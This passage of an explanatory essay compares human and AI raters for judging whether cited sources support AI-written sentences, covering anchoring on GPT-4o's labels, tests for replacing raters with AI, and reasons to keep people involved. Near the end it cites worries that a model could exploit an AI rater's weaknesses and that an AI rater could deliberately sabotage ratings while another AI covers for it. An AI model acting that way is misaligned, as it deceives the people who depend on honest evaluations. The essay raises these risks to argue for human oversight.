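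Human judges read a sentence from an AI-written answer and the first passage it cited, then marked whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. They worked from scratch on 22 topics, and on another 14 they first saw the label given by OpenAI's GPT-4o and could correct it. The judges agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its label first. The published tables imply kappas of about 0.33 and 0.57, respectively.

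Higher agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show that the judges became more accurate, and part of the increase could come from the change of topics. Cases in which GPT-4o marked "partial" and the judge marked "none" fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while cases in which it marked "full" and the judge marked "none" stayed at about 6%. This suggests that judges deferred to GPT-4o on close calls.

An independent judge then labelled 537 of the disputed items from scratch. On items that the original judges had also labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. On items where the original judges had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, this person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the original judge 37% of the time. Measured against this person's labels, even deliberate corrections were wrong more often than right, but those labels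 are only one more person's opinion.

Thakur and colleagues found that human judges had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of passages. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes missed the end of a sentence. When GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed, Meta's Llama 3.1 mostly agreed with GPT-4o. A second AI model may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes.

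*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives clearer evidence that suggestions influence labels, from a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. AI suggestions did not make the workers faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the AI's. When the researchers scored the AI against these labels, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms) was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they scored it against labels made without suggestions. A developer who tests an AI on labels it helped to make will therefore overrate it. Because the tasks were subjective, the experiment doesn't show that the labels became less accurate.

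Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that the problem comes from showing people the machine's answer before they have formed an opinion. They then tend to approve it, especially under time pressure, which Dietz calls "expensive theater". Sending people only the items the AI is uncertain about may not help, because the AI can be confident and wrong, as it was on those 125 sentences in DeepMind's study. But Dietz also opposes leaving experts to score long answers without support, because they get tired and their standards drift.

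Under Dietz's alternative, an expert first decides which facts a good answer must contain, and the AI then looks for those facts in every answer. For a question about avocados, the expert might note that the trade has attracted criminal gangs in Mexico. The AI rewrites the note as a question and finds the answers that address it. This keeps the AI from deciding what matters, but the AI can still match facts to answers incorrectly. Dietz presents a prototype but doesn't test whether it produces more accurate labels.

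A simpler precaution is to show raters the AI's label only after they have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what short texts reveal about the speaker, did this to keep the human judgements independent. The AI still caught things people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian.

### When may an AI replace a rater?

If an AI labels as well as the people it would assist, a developer may prefer to use it alone. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide:

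1. At least three people and the AI label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Set one person aside. On each item, check whether that person or the AI agrees with more of the others. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the AI.
4. The AI beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the AI's lower cost.
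5. Repeat this for each person. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

They suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with some form of prompt. Results varied even within a single task; in photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models could replace people in judging colour but had trouble with shape.

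One obvious objection is that the test rewards agreement with people, even when they are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "true" and "false", the best possible AI under their test always gives the majority's answer. If all three raters believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, an AI that says it isn't loses to each of them on that item.

In the earlier misconception example, raters were right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. An AI that was right about everything would score worse than the person set aside on the 14.6% of items where all three people were wrong, and better on only 3.8%. This 10.8-point gap exceeds the allowance for crowd workers, so the perfect AI should fail. An AI that was right on every ordinary question but repeated every misconception would be only 80% accurate, yet it would score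 about five points higher than the person and pass.

Calderon and colleagues assume that gold labels are unavailable, so they rely on a group of people. They recommend using experts where possible, and offer a version of their method that compares both the AI and ordinary raters with one trusted expert. Both suggestions help only if the experts don't share the misconception. They also warn that a researcher could make an AI look good by comparing it with weak raters.

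*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version for projects in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the AI passed in 35% of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when the researchers counted each model's best prompt.

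Omar and colleagues accept that agreement is "only a proxy" for accuracy, and that a bias shared by people and AI limits any test based on human labels. They could check the proxy on one dataset, a collection of small photographs with gold labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people labeled 94% of those photographs correctly, and the test is likely to be less trustworthy on questions that most people get wrong.

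### Should people stay in the loop?

Part of the case against using human raters is accuracy. DeepMind's AI rater was more accurate overall than its human raters, and when the humans rated every sentence, they could not match the AI even with its help. Jain and colleagues also cite a 2024 review which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. The AI in their study is now several generations old, and a better one might leave people fewer mistakes to correct. Programs such as SAFE already check claims without a person, and a developer who pays for a human opinion may unknowingly get an AI's, as OpenAI did from some contractors.

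Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep human raters. One is that people and AI make different mistakes, so a model that learned to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses might still fail to fool a person. They also worry that a future AI rater could deliberately sabotage its ratings, and that a second AI might not reveal this if it did the same. Finally, they argue that people have to be consulted about human values, but this matters little when the question is whether a sentence is true.

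The most immediate reason to keep human raters is that the AI makes confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of a system that accepts an AI's confident verdicts and passes on the rest, concludes that such errors are a reason not to let any automated judge decide important matters alone. A developer can look for these errors by having people judge a random sample of the items the AI was confident about, without showing them its answers. In the DeepMind data, the AI disagreed with the gold label on nearly 8% of the sentences it was confident about. A random sample of 200 such sentences would therefore contain about 15 disagreements, and someone would have to find out which answer was right.
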